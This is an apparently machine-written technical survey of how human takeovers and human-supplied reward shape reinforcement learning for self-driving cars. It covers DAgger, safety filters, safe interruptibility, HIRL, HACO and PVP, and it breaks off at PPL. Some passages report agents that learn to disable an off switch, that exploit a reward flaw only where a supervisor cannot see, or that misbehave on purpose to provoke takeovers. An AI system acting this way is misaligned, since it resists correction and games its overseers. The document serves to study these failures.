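# Human overrides and human-supplied reward in reinforcement learning for driving

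## Reinforcement learning for driving, and where a human can step in

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Researchers use it to teach cars to drive, mostly in simulators and sometimes on real roads. In much of this work, a human supervisor watches the car learn. The supervisor can take the wheel when the car is about to do something bad, and can add to or change the reward the car learns from. Both kinds of correction change how the car drives, but not always in the way the supervisor intended.

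### A car that learns to stay in its lane

Lane keeping is about the simplest driving task. In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) trained a two-seat Renault Twizy to keep its lane on 250 metres of private road, with one camera on the roof and a safety driver on board.

At each time step the car is in a state, s, which consists of the camera image, the current speed and the steering angle. It then takes an action, a, which sets a steering angle and a target speed. The rule that picks the action from the state is the policy, written π, and in this car it was a small neural network. After each step the car receives a reward, r, which is a single number. Kendall and colleagues used forward speed as the reward and ended the attempt, or episode, whenever the safety driver took control. The car therefore collected more reward the farther it drove before the driver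 stepped in.

The discounted return, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, gives later rewards less weight through a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Kendall and colleagues used γ = 0.9, which gives a reward ten steps away about 35% of the weight of an immediate one. With γ = 0.99, a common choice in simulators, it gets about 90%.

The central quantity in most of these algorithms is the action value, Q(s, a). It is the return that the car can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Nobody knows these values at the start, so the algorithm estimates them from one another, using the Bellman equation:

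Q(s, a) = r + γ Q(s′, π(s′))

Here s′ is the next state. After every step, the algorithm moves its estimate of the left side of the equation toward the value of the right side. Suppose each step in the lane earns 1, γ is 0.9, and the car is drifting toward the verge. The current estimate for steering left is 8. The car steers left, earns 1 and arrives in a state worth 10. The right side is then 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, so the estimate rises from 8 toward 10. If the car had kept drifting until the safety driver took over, the episode would have ended with no next state to count, and the right side would have been 1. The takeover lowers the value of drifting by cutting off all later reward, since it carries no penalty of its own in this scheme.

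Kendall and colleagues trained a critic network to estimate Q and, alongside it, a policy network to choose the actions the critic scored highest.

Each update needs only records of the state, action, reward, next state and whether the episode ended. The algorithm stores these records in a replay buffer and learns from old ones repeatedly. On the Twizy, 250 updates, each using 64 records, took about 25 seconds, during which the safety driver returned the car to the middle of the lane.

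An algorithm can soundly reuse old records only if it is off-policy, meaning that it can learn from actions its current policy would not choose. The algorithm in the Twizy is off-policy, as is the widely used soft actor-critic (SAC). An on-policy algorithm, such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), learns from fresh data produced by the current policy. When a human steps in, the action the policy proposes (the proposed action) differs from the action the car carries out (the executed action). One time step of this is an override, and an unbroken run of overrides, from when the supervisor takes control to when they hand it back, is a takeover. An off-policy algorithm can store the supervisor's steering in the buffer as more experience, but an on-policy algorithm has no natural way to use it because the current policy did not produce it.

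The Twizy learned quickly. It covered about 7 metres per takeover when steering at random and about 23 when driving straight. After 35 training episodes, the learned policy covered 143 metres per takeover. A version that first compressed the camera image drove the whole route without a takeover after 11 episodes, or 15 minutes. These are best runs at no more than 10 km/h on one short road. Kendall and colleagues also pointed out that their reward gives the car less to learn from as it improves, because takeovers become rare.

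### Crashes, and rewards that tolerate them

A policy that starts from random parameters has to make mistakes to learn which actions are mistakes. *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) reports about 2,800 collisions for SAC and 24,300 for PPO during one million training steps in a simulator, even though both lost reward for every collision. After training, SAC reached its destination in 82% of test drives and PPO in 69%. No one would accept so many collisions on a public road, which is the plainest reason for putting a supervisor in the loop.

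The other difficulty is the reward. *Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that lane-keeping rewards almost always include distance from the centre line. This is easy to measure, but it describes only one way of driving well and ignores progress towards the destination. It also discourages the car from leaving the centre, even to give a wobbling cyclist more room. A fuller reward has to weigh progress against collisions, the law, fuel, comfort and the interests of people outside the car. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the right weights also change with region, weather and road type.

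*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) audited nine published reward functions for driving and found that seven gave a higher score to a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination than to a car that stays parked. The paper also calculated how often a car could crash before each reward would favour leaving it parked. By this measure, none of the nine required safer driving than the paper's rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17, although one had been written for a racing game. All eight research teams that described their design process had tuned the reward by hand until the car behaved acceptably.

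One defence of lenient rewards is that a large collision penalty can stop an agent from learning to drive. While the agent still drives badly, it may in fact earn more reward by not setting off, and so it never improves. Knox and colleagues accept this but reply that designers can start from a decent policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true level as the driving improves. That seems right, though somebody still has to decide what the true level is.

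### Copying a driver

Behaviour cloning is one way to train a driving network without a reward. A person drives while a recorder stores each state with the action the person took, and the network learns to predict the action from the state. This is ordinary supervised learning and involves no crashes during training, but problems arise when the network drives.

If the network errs with probability ε per step on the states the human visited, the chance of at least one error over a drive of T steps is roughly Tε. After that first error, the car may be in a situation missing from the human's data, such as at an odd angle near the kerb, and it may get every remaining step wrong. That is up to T further mistakes, so the expected total can reach T²ε. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a drive of 100 steps, the total can reach 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if errors were independent. The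 underlying problem is distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the training data and those the car later encounters.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, addressed this problem with the algorithm DAgger (dataset aggregation). The learner does some or all of the driving, and for every state it reaches, the expert gives the action they would have taken. These state-action pairs are added to the dataset, the network trains on everything collected so far, and the cycle repeats. The data then cover the learner's own mistakes and how to recover from them.

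With enough rounds, the extra cost over the expert falls to about uTε, where ε is now the error on states that the learners reach, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert drives from then on. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to the length of the drive. If the expert cannot recover, u can be as large as T and the advantage over cloning disappears. Driving includes both recoverable mistakes, such as drifting within the lane, and unrecoverable ones, such as pulling out in front of a lorry.

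In a kart-racing game, Ross and colleagues found that more laps of expert driving did not improve a cloned policy, because the laps were all alike. After 15 rounds of one lap each, DAgger produced a policy that never fell off the track.

DAgger is awkward for a human expert, though, because the car may not respond to their steering. In some versions, a weighted random choice at every step determines whether the car follows the human or the learned policy, which feels to the person at the wheel like a lag in the controls. People respond by overcorrecting, and the overcorrections go into the dataset as expert labels.

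In 2018 Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues introduced *HG-DAgger*, a human-gated version of DAgger in which a human supervisor decides when to switch control. The learner drives until the supervisor judges the situation unsafe and takes over. The supervisor then has sole control until they choose to give it back, and only the steps in between become new training data. They tested it on a real car weaving between simulated parked vehicles. The supervisor took control by turning the wheel and returned it by pressing a button. Behavior cloning, DAgger and HG-DAgger all began from 10,000 steps of cloned driving and added at most 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In the road tests the cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times, DAgger had one of each, and HG-DAgger had none. Kelly and colleagues warn that so few test drives prove little. In a later simulator comparison by Li and colleagues,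 HG-DAgger succeeded on only 4% of unseen scenes, though that was a single run.

Two features of HG-DAgger matter for later work. It depends on a supervisor who can spot danger and react in time, as its designers acknowledge. It also discards information, because the dataset keeps what the human did but not what the car had been about to do, or any of the driving that the human saw no need to correct.

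### Actions, judgements and demonstrations

A demonstration is a stretch of driving done entirely by the human. It shows good driving in the states that good driving leads to, and it requires someone who can do the task.

A person can replace the car's action during the car's own attempt at driving. The replacement applies to a state the learner reached by its own actions, and it indicates both that the proposed action was unacceptable and what to do instead. Some schemes use only the first kind of information. In Human Intervention RL, for example, the person blocks catastrophic actions.

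A supervisor giving a judgement rates the learner's behaviour without supplying an action, for example by giving a plus or a minus or by choosing the better of two short clips. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, stress that this requires less of people, since a poor driver can still recognise good driving. In one experiment they describe, the trained program outperformed its trainers. But a minus is ambiguous. Some algorithms treat it as part of the reward, and others as a comparison with how the learner currently behaves. According to Zhang and colleagues, whether learning converges depends critically on whether the algorithm's assumption matches what the person meant.

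Goecks (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems*, draws much the same distinction between demonstration, intervention and evaluation, and combines them in a single training cycle for drones. Driving studies also combine them. A takeover can serve both as an action for the policy to copy and as a negative evaluation of the policy, and these two uses can have quite different effects on what the car learns.

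### Simulators and scores

Most of the evidence comes from two simulators. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) introduced a detailed urban simulator with pedestrians, traffic and changeable weather. It began with two towns, one with 2.9 km of road for training and another with 1.4 km for testing. The original reward increased with speed and progress toward the goal, and decreased with collision damage and any overlap with the pavement or the opposite lane. With traffic present, reinforcement learning at first completed only 7% of drives in the training town and 2% in the new one, after the equivalent of 12 days of driving. Imitation learning from 14 hours of human driving completed 83% and 38%. By 2022, a PPO baseline that Li and colleagues trained on a simplified overhead view reached 35% in the second town, on a somewhat different task. CARLA is still widely used and now has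 more towns. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) ran its tests on six of them.

*MetaDrive* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2021) gives up realistic images for speed and variety. It assembles maps at random from blocks such as curves, ramps, roundabouts and junctions, so researchers can train on one set of maps and test on another. This matters because policies trained on a single map did far worse on new ones. The car usually senses its surroundings through 240 simulated laser distances. The standard reward gives about a point per metre of progress and a little for speed, adds 10 for arriving, and subtracts 5 for crashing or leaving the road. A car that crashes after 100 metres therefore collects around 95 points and a parked car collects none, so this reward would fail the test that Knox and colleagues set.

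The important scores come from held-out tests, where the car drives without a supervisor on scenes it did not train on. The success rate is the share of test drives that reach the destination, which can include drives with collisions. The original CARLA benchmark set a time limit but let a car continue after a collision, and the MetaDrive scenes with obstacles on the road also let it continue.

Studies also measure safety violations. In MetaDrive, each collision adds 1 to a running cost. Studies report either the average cost per test drive, which measures the safety of the finished policy, or the total cost over the whole of training, which measures the violations that occurred while the policy was being learned. Route completion is the share of the planned route that the car covers before the drive ends, so a car that fails near the finish scores higher than one that fails at the first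 bend.

The takeover rate is the share of training steps at which the supervisor was in control. In Li and colleagues' main experiment, the human drove for 8,316 of 30,000 steps, or 28%. In a MetaDrive session recorded for *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025), which took less than 12 minutes, the human drove for about 1,800 of 10,000 steps. A falling rate may mean that the car is driving better, or that the supervisor has grown tired or more trusting. Knox and colleagues similarly criticize miles per disengagement, which California requires companies to report for their test cars, because a cautious safety driver makes that number worse while preventing collisions.

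## Overriding an action: what changes in the learning problem

Li and colleagues write the override rule, which applies at every time step of training, as

executed action = I · human action + (1 − I) · proposed action

where I is 1 when the supervisor intervenes and 0 otherwise. Its value depends on both the state and the proposed action.

While training lasts, then, the car drives neither by its own policy nor by the supervisor's. With πₙ for the car's policy and π_h for the human's, the mixed behaviour policy is

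π_b(a | s) = πₙ(a | s) (1 − I(s, a)) + π_h(a | s) G(s)

Here G(s) is the probability that the car proposes an action the supervisor will reject. Accepted actions keep the probability that the car's policy gave them, and the supervisor's own habits determine how the remaining probability, G(s), is divided among actions. Suppose that, near a parked van, the policy steers left 60% of the time, goes straight 30% of the time and steers right 10% of the time. The supervisor rejects the last two and always steers left instead. G(s) is then 0.4, and the executed action is always "left". Someone who saw only the executed actions would think the driver was faultless, although the car alone would choose wrongly on 40% of approaches.

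### A different environment

The same facts look different from the side of the learning algorithm, which puts in a proposed action and gets back a reward and a next state. If P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, then with a supervisor on board the probability becomes

P̃(s′ | s, a) = (1 − I(s, a)) P(s′ | s, a) + I(s, a) Σ π_h(b | s) P(s′ | s, b)

where the sum runs over the actions b that the human might choose. The reward changes in the same way. Steering towards the ditch used to lead into the ditch, and now it leads back to the middle of the lane. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, remarked that frequent blocking in effect changes a game's transition function. They thought this might make the game harder to learn, but saw no sign of it in their experiments.

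Researchers have analysed this in more detail for automatic safety filters that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, compare two ways of describing such a filter. It can be treated as part of the environment, whose transitions and rewards then change as described above, or as the last layer of the policy, which leaves the environment unchanged. They prove that the best achievable value is the same either way. With a deterministic policy, though, the second description requires the derivative of the corrected action with respect to the proposed one, which a human supervisor cannot supply. Supervised driving therefore mostly ends up with the first description.

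Learning in the altered environment is sound if the supervisor behaves consistently. Problems begin when the supervisor leaves the car and the transition dynamics change from P̃ back to P.

### A skid on a bend

Suppose that taking a bend slowly gives a reward of 6. Taking it fast gives 10 half the time and otherwise starts a skid, in which the car must choose again. In the skid, holding course gives −100 and braking gives 8. Without discounting, the best plan is to take the bend fast and brake if the car skids, which gives an average reward of ½ × 10 + ½ × 8 = 9. The car's current policy in a skid is to hold course, but the supervisor always brakes.

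If the algorithm logs the rescue under the proposed action, it records a skid, the action "hold course" and a reward of 8. Holding course therefore looks worth 8, and taking the bend fast looks worth 9, which is better than 6. Going fast does earn 9 with this supervisor on board, but without the supervisor the same policy averages ½ × 10 + ½ × (−100) = −45.

Nothing in this log pushes the car towards braking either. Proposing to brake would also have earned 8, so the two actions look equally good. Markgraf and colleagues use the term "action aliasing" for cases where several unsafe proposals lead to the same executed action, and so to the same reward. For example, if a supervisor gives the same correction whether the car proposes to steer 10, 20 or 40 degrees towards the verge, the critic learns one value for all three proposals. A policy network improves by following the slope of the critic,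 which is zero here. In an illustration with a simulated quadrotor, Markgraf and colleagues updated a policy 50 times against such a critic, and the policy's proposed action never reached the safe range. An inaccurate critic can help by accident, since its errors leave some slope. The usual remedy is a takeover penalty that grows with the distance between the proposed and executed actions.

If the algorithm instead logs the executed action, the record contains a skid, the action "brake" and a reward of 8, so braking gets the correct credit. But holding course during a skid never appears in the data, because the supervisor always overrides it. Its value is the network's initial estimate or one carried over from other situations. If that value is 0, the policy switches to braking and the car earns 9 on its own. If it is 20, the car keeps proposing to hold course, the supervisor keeps braking,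 and the data never include an outcome that would correct the estimate. An algorithm that assumes the car will take the highest-valued action next then values the fast approach at ½ × 10 + ½ × 20 = 15.

A supervisor who occasionally reacted too late would supply the missing data, but only by allowing a crash. If the log stores executed actions, the first such crash is also the first record of holding course, with a value of −100. If it stores proposed actions instead, the crash is averaged with all the rescues. Holding course then appears to be worth 8 − 108p, where p is the fraction of skids the supervisor misses, and the fast approach still looks better than the slow one until p exceeds 1 in 18, or nearly 6%.

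### Which action to store

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes four ways to record an override. The algorithm can store the proposed action with the reward that the executed action earned, either unchanged or with a penalty added. It can instead store the executed action, or keep two records, one of the executed action and one of the proposed action with its penalty.

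*Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) explains that an on-policy method such as PPO has to store the proposed action, while an off-policy method can store either that action or the one executed.

Krasowski and colleagues tried all four on two simulated control tasks, balancing a pendulum and steadying a quadrotor, with five algorithms and ten runs of each. The quadrotor results were clearer. Storing the executed action lowered the reward, noticeably so with PPO, when the safety program replaced an unsafe action with a randomly chosen safe one, but it helped when the program made only the smallest correction needed. They attribute this to a full replacement being farther from anything the policy would have done. Records with a penalty gave the best results under both kinds of correction. They therefore advise storing executed actions only with off-policy methods.

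A human takeover is much closer to a full replacement than to a smallest correction, because a driver who grabs the wheel steers as they see fit rather than changing the angle just enough to make it acceptable. So the advice probably applies to cars too. The effects may differ in size, however, because the safety program stayed on throughout these experiments and nobody measured how the policies performed without it.

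Recent work on safety filters is still divided on whether to learn from the executed action or only from the proposed one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends that the critic learn from the executed action as well as the unsafe proposal. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), robots learn by playing against each other while a filter corrects their actions, and the learning algorithm gets no explicit information about the filter and no extra reward term for overrides. According to *RECREG* (2026), an earlier method, Recovery RL, also treats the proposed action as if it had been executed.

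Much of this disagreement is resolved by specifying whether the filter will remain after training. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training inside a filter need not reduce performance, as long as the same filter runs when the policy is deployed. For a car that always drives with its braking supervisor, 9 is the correct value of the fast approach. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) had already accepted that the filter, which it calls a "shield", must stay on permanently if the algorithm credits an unsafe proposal with the reward of its safe replacement, because the agent then never has to learn to avoid the unsafe proposal.

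Unlike a program that overrides actions, a human supervisor usually can't stay on permanently. Li and colleagues warn that a policy that maximizes the value learned while sharing control with a human will fail when the car drives alone. Near the edge of the road, for instance, the policy may steer off it, because doing so in training reliably led the human to take over and drive well for a while.

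### Algorithms that ignore overrides, and algorithms that adapt

Whether a learner learns to rely on its supervisor or avoid them also depends on how its algorithm estimates the value of the next state. The theory concerns two algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa. Both store action values in a table and update them with the Bellman equation. For the next state's value, Q-learning uses the highest action value in that state, whatever the agent then does, while Sarsa uses the value of the action the agent actually carries out there.

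In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong ask when an agent can be interrupted repeatedly without learning from the interruptions. They imagine a robot that can sort boxes in a warehouse or earn more reward by fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. If the robot learns from these interruptions in the ordinary way, it comes to value going outside less and tends to stay indoors, which nobody intended.

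"Safely Interruptible Agents" first describes an interruption as a temporary change of policy rather than an event in the world. In state s, the agent follows an interruption policy with probability θ·I(s) and its own policy otherwise. In this version, I depends only on the state, and θ keeps the probability below 1. An agent is safely interruptible if its own policy still converges to the behaviour that would be best if no interruption ever happened again.

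Q-learning passes this test, but Sarsa fails it. The proof uses a small example with γ = 0.5. An agent can stay where it is and earn 0.9 per step, worth 1.8 in total, or move through a second state and earn 1 per step, worth 2. Interruptions happen only in the second state, and each one cuts that step's reward to 0. If they occur at least half the time, the route through the second state is worth less than 1.75. Sarsa learns this lower value, so the agent stays where it is. Q-learning still values the route at 2 because it never uses the forced action to value the next step. Orseau and Armstrong also repair Sarsa by having it value the next step with an action drawn from its own policy instead of the one the interruption imposed.

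Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the analysis to overrides that depend on the proposed action, or even on the whole policy. They show that the repaired Sarsa (their "virtual Sarsa") ignores overrides just as Q-learning does, even though it is on-policy. Earlier researchers had suspected that off-policy algorithms ignore overrides and on-policy ones adapt to them. The paper also covers evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and keep those with the highest total reward.

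They trained all four on two small grid worlds. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent from moving unless the agent first disables its off switch. In the other, the agent can drink a bottle of whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions are random.

| Algorithm | What it uses to value the next step | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | the best-looking action | no | yes |
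| Virtual Sarsa | an action drawn from its own policy | no | yes |
| Ordinary Sarsa | the action actually executed | yes | no |
| Evolution strategies | nothing; it compares total rewards | yes | no |

Neither pair of algorithms behaves well in both the off-switch and whisky worlds. An algorithm that leaves the off switch alone does so because it ignores modifications to its actions, so it also ignores how the whisky will affect it.

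In a third test, which has more to do with supervision, the agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it for real. Either way, it can complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward, which earns one more point. If it chooses the real task, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation and aborts the attempt, with a penalty of 3 points, if the policy exploits the flaw there. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa chose the real task and tried to exploit the flaw, and the supervisor aborted every attempt. Ordinary Sarsa chose the simulation, where nobody intervenes. Evolution strategies found the policy with the highest reward, which completes the task honestly in simulation and exploits the flaw for real. Each algorithm produced the same behavior in all 100 of its training runs. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa are preferable despite their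 low scores, because their failures make the faulty reward obvious to the supervisor.

An algorithm that ignores overrides is the natural choice for a car that will one day drive alone. But Q-learning ignores them only if its records contain the executed action. Langlois and Everitt point out that if the algorithm instead observes the action chosen before the override, the override becomes part of the environment, and Q-learning adapts to it. The car that valued the fast approach at 9 learned in this way.

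Of the algorithms common in driving, SAC resembles virtual Sarsa in that its critic values the next step using an action from the current policy. It should ignore later overrides if the replay buffer holds executed actions. PPO scores an action by the rewards that followed, including those the supervisor earned, so it doesn't filter out the effects of takeovers. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search methods, the family that includes PPO, can be made safely interruptible.

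### What the proofs require

These guarantees hold for a finite table of states and actions, and only if the agent executes every action in every state infinitely often, including holding course in a skid on the bend. The cap θ allows this by limiting how often the supervisor overrides the agent. One schedule that Orseau and Armstrong prove sufficient sets θ to 1 − c/√n on the nth visit to a state, with c at most 1. With c = 1, the supervisor does not override the agent in one skid in ten around the hundredth visit and one in a hundred around the ten-thousandth, or about 200 of the first 10,000 in total. A smaller c lowers this total, but it still grows without limit.

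No one would supervise a real car under those conditions, because the proof holds only if the car repeatedly holds course in a skid, which the supervisor is there to prevent. Ordinary exploration doesn't help, since the supervisor overrides dangerous actions whether the car chose them randomly or deliberately.

A deep network doesn't need to visit every state, because it generalizes. Its estimate for holding course in a skid may come from skids on other bends, which would be useful, or from straight roads, where holding course is right and the estimate would therefore be misleading. The proofs don't establish which will happen. They also assume that a table entry changes only when new data about that entry arrive. In a network, every update changes weights that all the estimates share, so an estimate can get worse while the car is learning something else.

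### Blocking and penalties in Pong

Saunders and colleagues ran into this second problem when they tested Human Intervention RL (HIRL) on Atari games. At each step, the human looks at the state and the proposed action. If the action is catastrophic, the human sends a safe one to the game instead and replaces the agent's reward with a penalty. HIRL assigns the penalty to the proposed action, so this is the second of Krasowski and colleagues' four kinds of record. On the bend, the penalty would break the tie between holding course and braking if the car sometimes proposed to brake and the penalty was a sensible size. After about four and a half hours, a classifier trained on the human's decisions took over the blocking.

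In Pong, a catastrophe occurred when the agent's paddle came close to the bottom of the screen. This does no harm in the ordinary game, so the agent had no other reason to avoid it, and without oversight it caused more than ten thousand catastrophes. The safe replacement action was always "up". The agent learned with A3C, an on-policy method.

The main comparison was with an agent that received the penalty but was protected only at the start of training, when a human blocked its catastrophic actions, as with HIRL. After that, the actions went through, and each one brought a penalty larger than the best total reward the agent could hope to collect in an episode. One might therefore expect the agent to stop taking them after a few penalties.

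The blocked agent mastered the game without causing a catastrophe. The agent trained with only the penalty learned the game more slowly. It came to avoid the zone most of the time, but its rate of catastrophes levelled off above zero.

Saunders and colleagues investigated why the blocked agent still attempted a catastrophic action about once in every hundred episodes. An A3C policy picks its actions at random according to learned probabilities, so the agent might have chosen these actions by chance. It might also have forgotten to avoid them as it continued learning. They could remove the randomness by always taking the most probable action, and stop the learning by setting the learning rate to zero.

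| Choice of action | Still learning? | Attempted catastrophes per episode (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Random, by learned probabilities | yes | 0.012 (0.004) |
| Always the most probable | yes | 0.079 (0.017) |
| Random, by learned probabilities | no | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Always the most probable | no | 0 (0) |

The second row is more than six times higher than the first, but it should be lower if chance were the main cause. The rate falls only when learning stops. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, the probability its network gave to a catastrophic action kept fluctuating between one in a billion and 0.3. Forgetting is the most likely explanation, because an agent that stays away from the bottom of the screen produces no new data about it, and an on-policy algorithm doesn't keep the old data. In principle, though, any instability caused by constant updating could produce this pattern.

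On this reading, the blocked agent also forgot, but when it tried the bottom of the screen again, it only received another penalty. The unprotected agent caused a catastrophe each time it was reminded.

Off-policy algorithms should forget less because they use replay buffers, but there is little evidence for this here. In Space Invaders, Saunders and colleagues used an off-policy algorithm with a buffer of a million records, and the agent trained with only the penalty also showed no sign of reaching zero catastrophes. But the algorithm clipped every reward to +1 or −1, so the penalty could not outweigh the rewards the agent stood to gain.

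Pong is also an easy case for blocking, because the paddle can move up at the last moment and the human needs no skill at the game to see that it should. Saunders and colleagues chose catastrophes that can be avoided this way, and they expect the scheme to be less useful for others. A car drifting out of its lane can also be corrected at the last moment, but one that enters a bend much too fast may have no safe action left by the time it starts to skid.

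## Learning from the human's corrective action without a reward function

In the skid example, logging the supervisor's braking gave the critic no information about holding course, because the car never got to try it. But the override itself supplies some of the missing information, since the supervisor evidently thinks braking is better than holding course in that state. Three methods, HACO (2022), PVP (2023) and PPL (2025), train a driving policy from such comparisons without a reward function. Bolei Zhou is an author of all three.

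At each step the learner receives the state s, the proposed action a_n and the next state s′, plus the human's action a_h if the human was in control. It gets no score for progress, speed or collisions. HACO and PVP turn the comparisons between a_n and a_h into a proxy value, which replaces the action value Q in an ordinary off-policy algorithm. PPL uses no values and changes the policy's action probabilities directly.

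### HACO: ranking the human's action above the car's

In Human-AI Copilot Optimization (HACO), Li and colleagues train the critic to minimize

I · [Q(s, a_n) − Q(s, a_h)] + [y − Q(s, a)]²

where I is 1 during a takeover and 0 otherwise, a is the executed action, and

y = γ [Q(s′, a′) − α log π(a′ | s′)]

with a′ drawn from the car's current policy in the next state. The first term comes from conservative Q-learning, which researchers designed to stop a critic from overrating actions that are missing from its data.

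Suppose the car is heading straight for a parked van and the supervisor steers left. The critic gives "straight on" a value of 0.5 and "left" 0.2. The slope of the first term is +1 for "straight on" and −1 for "left", whatever their values are. With a step size of 0.1, one update moves "straight on" to 0.4 and "left" to 0.3, and a second update gives "left" the higher value.

The second term is the Bellman equation without its reward. It applies to every step, corrected or not, and passes value back from each state to the one before. If the bracket in y equals 0.4 and γ is 0.9, the target for "left" is 0.36, so this term adds another 0.03 to "left" in the first update. "Straight on" has no target in this term because the car never carried it out.

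The α term rewards entropy, meaning variety in the car's choices. With α = 0.1, an action the policy picks with probability 0.25 adds 0.14 to the bracket, while one it picks with probability 0.9 adds only 0.01. The policy also gets this bonus directly, since it maximizes Q(s, a) − α log π(a | s), less a cost for causing takeovers. Li and colleagues included the term because a car that explores too little rarely reaches the states the human prefers, so those states' high values have little chance to spread.

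When values are stored in a table, the two terms together make the value of the human's action settle at ½ above its target y, exactly as if every override had earned a reward of ½. Over a long takeover with γ = 0.9, the extra value can add up to 5. States in which the human takes over therefore look valuable, which can produce the failure Li and colleagues warned about. When they removed the takeover cost, the car drove straight for the edge of the road and never reached its destination in tests.

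When the human took over less often and drove for longer each time, the success rate fell from 83% to 40%. This was a single run, and the takeover cost also became sparser, so the result doesn't show which of the two changes caused the drop.

### PVP: fixed values of +1 and −1

Nothing in HACO's first term says how far apart the two values should be. In the table, the value of "straight on" falls by 0.1 every time the algorithm replays that record, without limit. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, a paper first presented in 2023, give both actions a fixed target instead. Their method, PVP, minimizes

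I · {[Q(s, a_h) − 1]² + [Q(s, a_n) + 1]²} + [Q(s, a) − γ max Q(s′, a′)]²

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state.

Beside the parked van, the slope for "left" is now 2 × (0.2 − 1) = −1.6, and for "straight on" it is 2 × (0.5 + 1) = 3. With the same step size as before, "left" rises from 0.2 to 0.36 and "straight on" falls from 0.5 to 0.2. The corrections shrink as the values approach +1 and −1. Multiplying out the squares gives twice HACO's first term, plus a constant, plus the squares of the two values, which keep the values from growing without limit.

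A reward of −1 for the actions that the human rejected can't be used in a Bellman update, because the update requires the state that followed the action, and nobody knows what would have followed an action that the car never carried out. That leaves only a reward of +1 for the human's actions. Peng and colleagues tried this reward and found that the car learned only to misbehave constantly, because this kept the human in control and the reward coming.

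PVP's last term spreads the fixed values to steps that the human did not correct. Suppose the car was driving itself in the step just before the takeover, and the critic values that step at 0.3. Once "left" has a value close to 1, the target for the earlier step is 0.9, and one update moves its value from 0.3 to 0.42. The step before that tends towards 0.81, and the one before that towards 0.73. The −1 hardly spreads, because the target uses the highest value in the next state, which is the human's +1. The step that took the car towards the van therefore ends up with nearly the same value as the human's steering away from it.

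PVP also stores the human's steps and the car's steps in separate buffers and takes half of every batch from each. Takeovers become rare as the car improves, so a single buffer would fill up with the car's own driving. If it held 9,000 of the car's steps and 1,000 of the human's, a random batch of 100 would contain about ten human steps. Pulling away at the start of a drive takes only a moment, so it leaves few records, and Peng and colleagues had noticed cars forgetting how to do it even though the human had shown them several times.

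The policy in PVP is deterministic, so it always proposes the same action in the same state. Supervisors had complained that a car whose actions varied randomly was tiring to watch and hard to correct.

### Which parts of PVP do the work

Peng and colleagues removed these parts one at a time, with real people supervising.

| Version of PVP | Simulator | Steps driven by the human | Test success |
|---|---|---|---|
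| Full | MetaDrive | 14,600 | 0.857 |
| No value spreading | MetaDrive | 13,500 | 0.220 |
| Full | CARLA | 6,600 | 0.73 |
| No balanced sampling | CARLA | 2,800 | 0.33 |
| No records of uncorrected driving | CARLA | 4,200 | 0.33 |
| Stochastic policy | CARLA | 12,300 | 0.20 |
| HACO-style loss without fixed values | CARLA | 8,000 | 0.27 |

Removing value spreading causes the largest drop, and the human's help can't explain it because the amount of human driving hardly changed. The car apparently learns little from the +1 and −1 labels unless their values spread to the states in between. The fifth row also supports this, since success more than halved when the algorithm discarded the car's uncorrected driving.

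The other rows are harder to interpret because the amount of human driving varied so much. The version without balanced sampling had less than half as much to learn from as the full version. The stochastic version had almost twice as much and still did worst, which fits the supervisors' complaint that the car swerved too suddenly for them to respond. All scores come from each run's best checkpoint, and the paper reports variation between runs only for the full method.

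Randomness may not be harmful in itself. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration*, replaced PVP's single value with a probability distribution over values and used a stochastic policy. Averaged over three runs each, their version succeeded in 83% of MetaDrive tests and their rerun of ordinary PVP succeeded in 81%. The rerun also shows that another team could reproduce PVP's main result. Peng and colleagues also found that HACO's success rate in CARLA fell from 0.40 to 0.20 when they made it deterministic.

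*Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (Peng, Liu and Zhou, 2025) trains the policy both to choose actions with a high proxy value and to give a high probability to the human's action in every corrected state. The second objective is the behaviour cloning loss, −log π(a_h | s), which keeps the policy close to actions the critic was trained on. The critic is otherwise the same as in PVP. The method, PVP4Real, trained two real mobile robots from scratch in 15 minutes or less.

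### PPL: the same correction in predicted states

A supervisor who sees trouble coming takes over early, so the car never reaches the most dangerous states. The data therefore lacks those states, although the car may well reach them when it drives alone. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (PPL) uses predictions to fill this gap.

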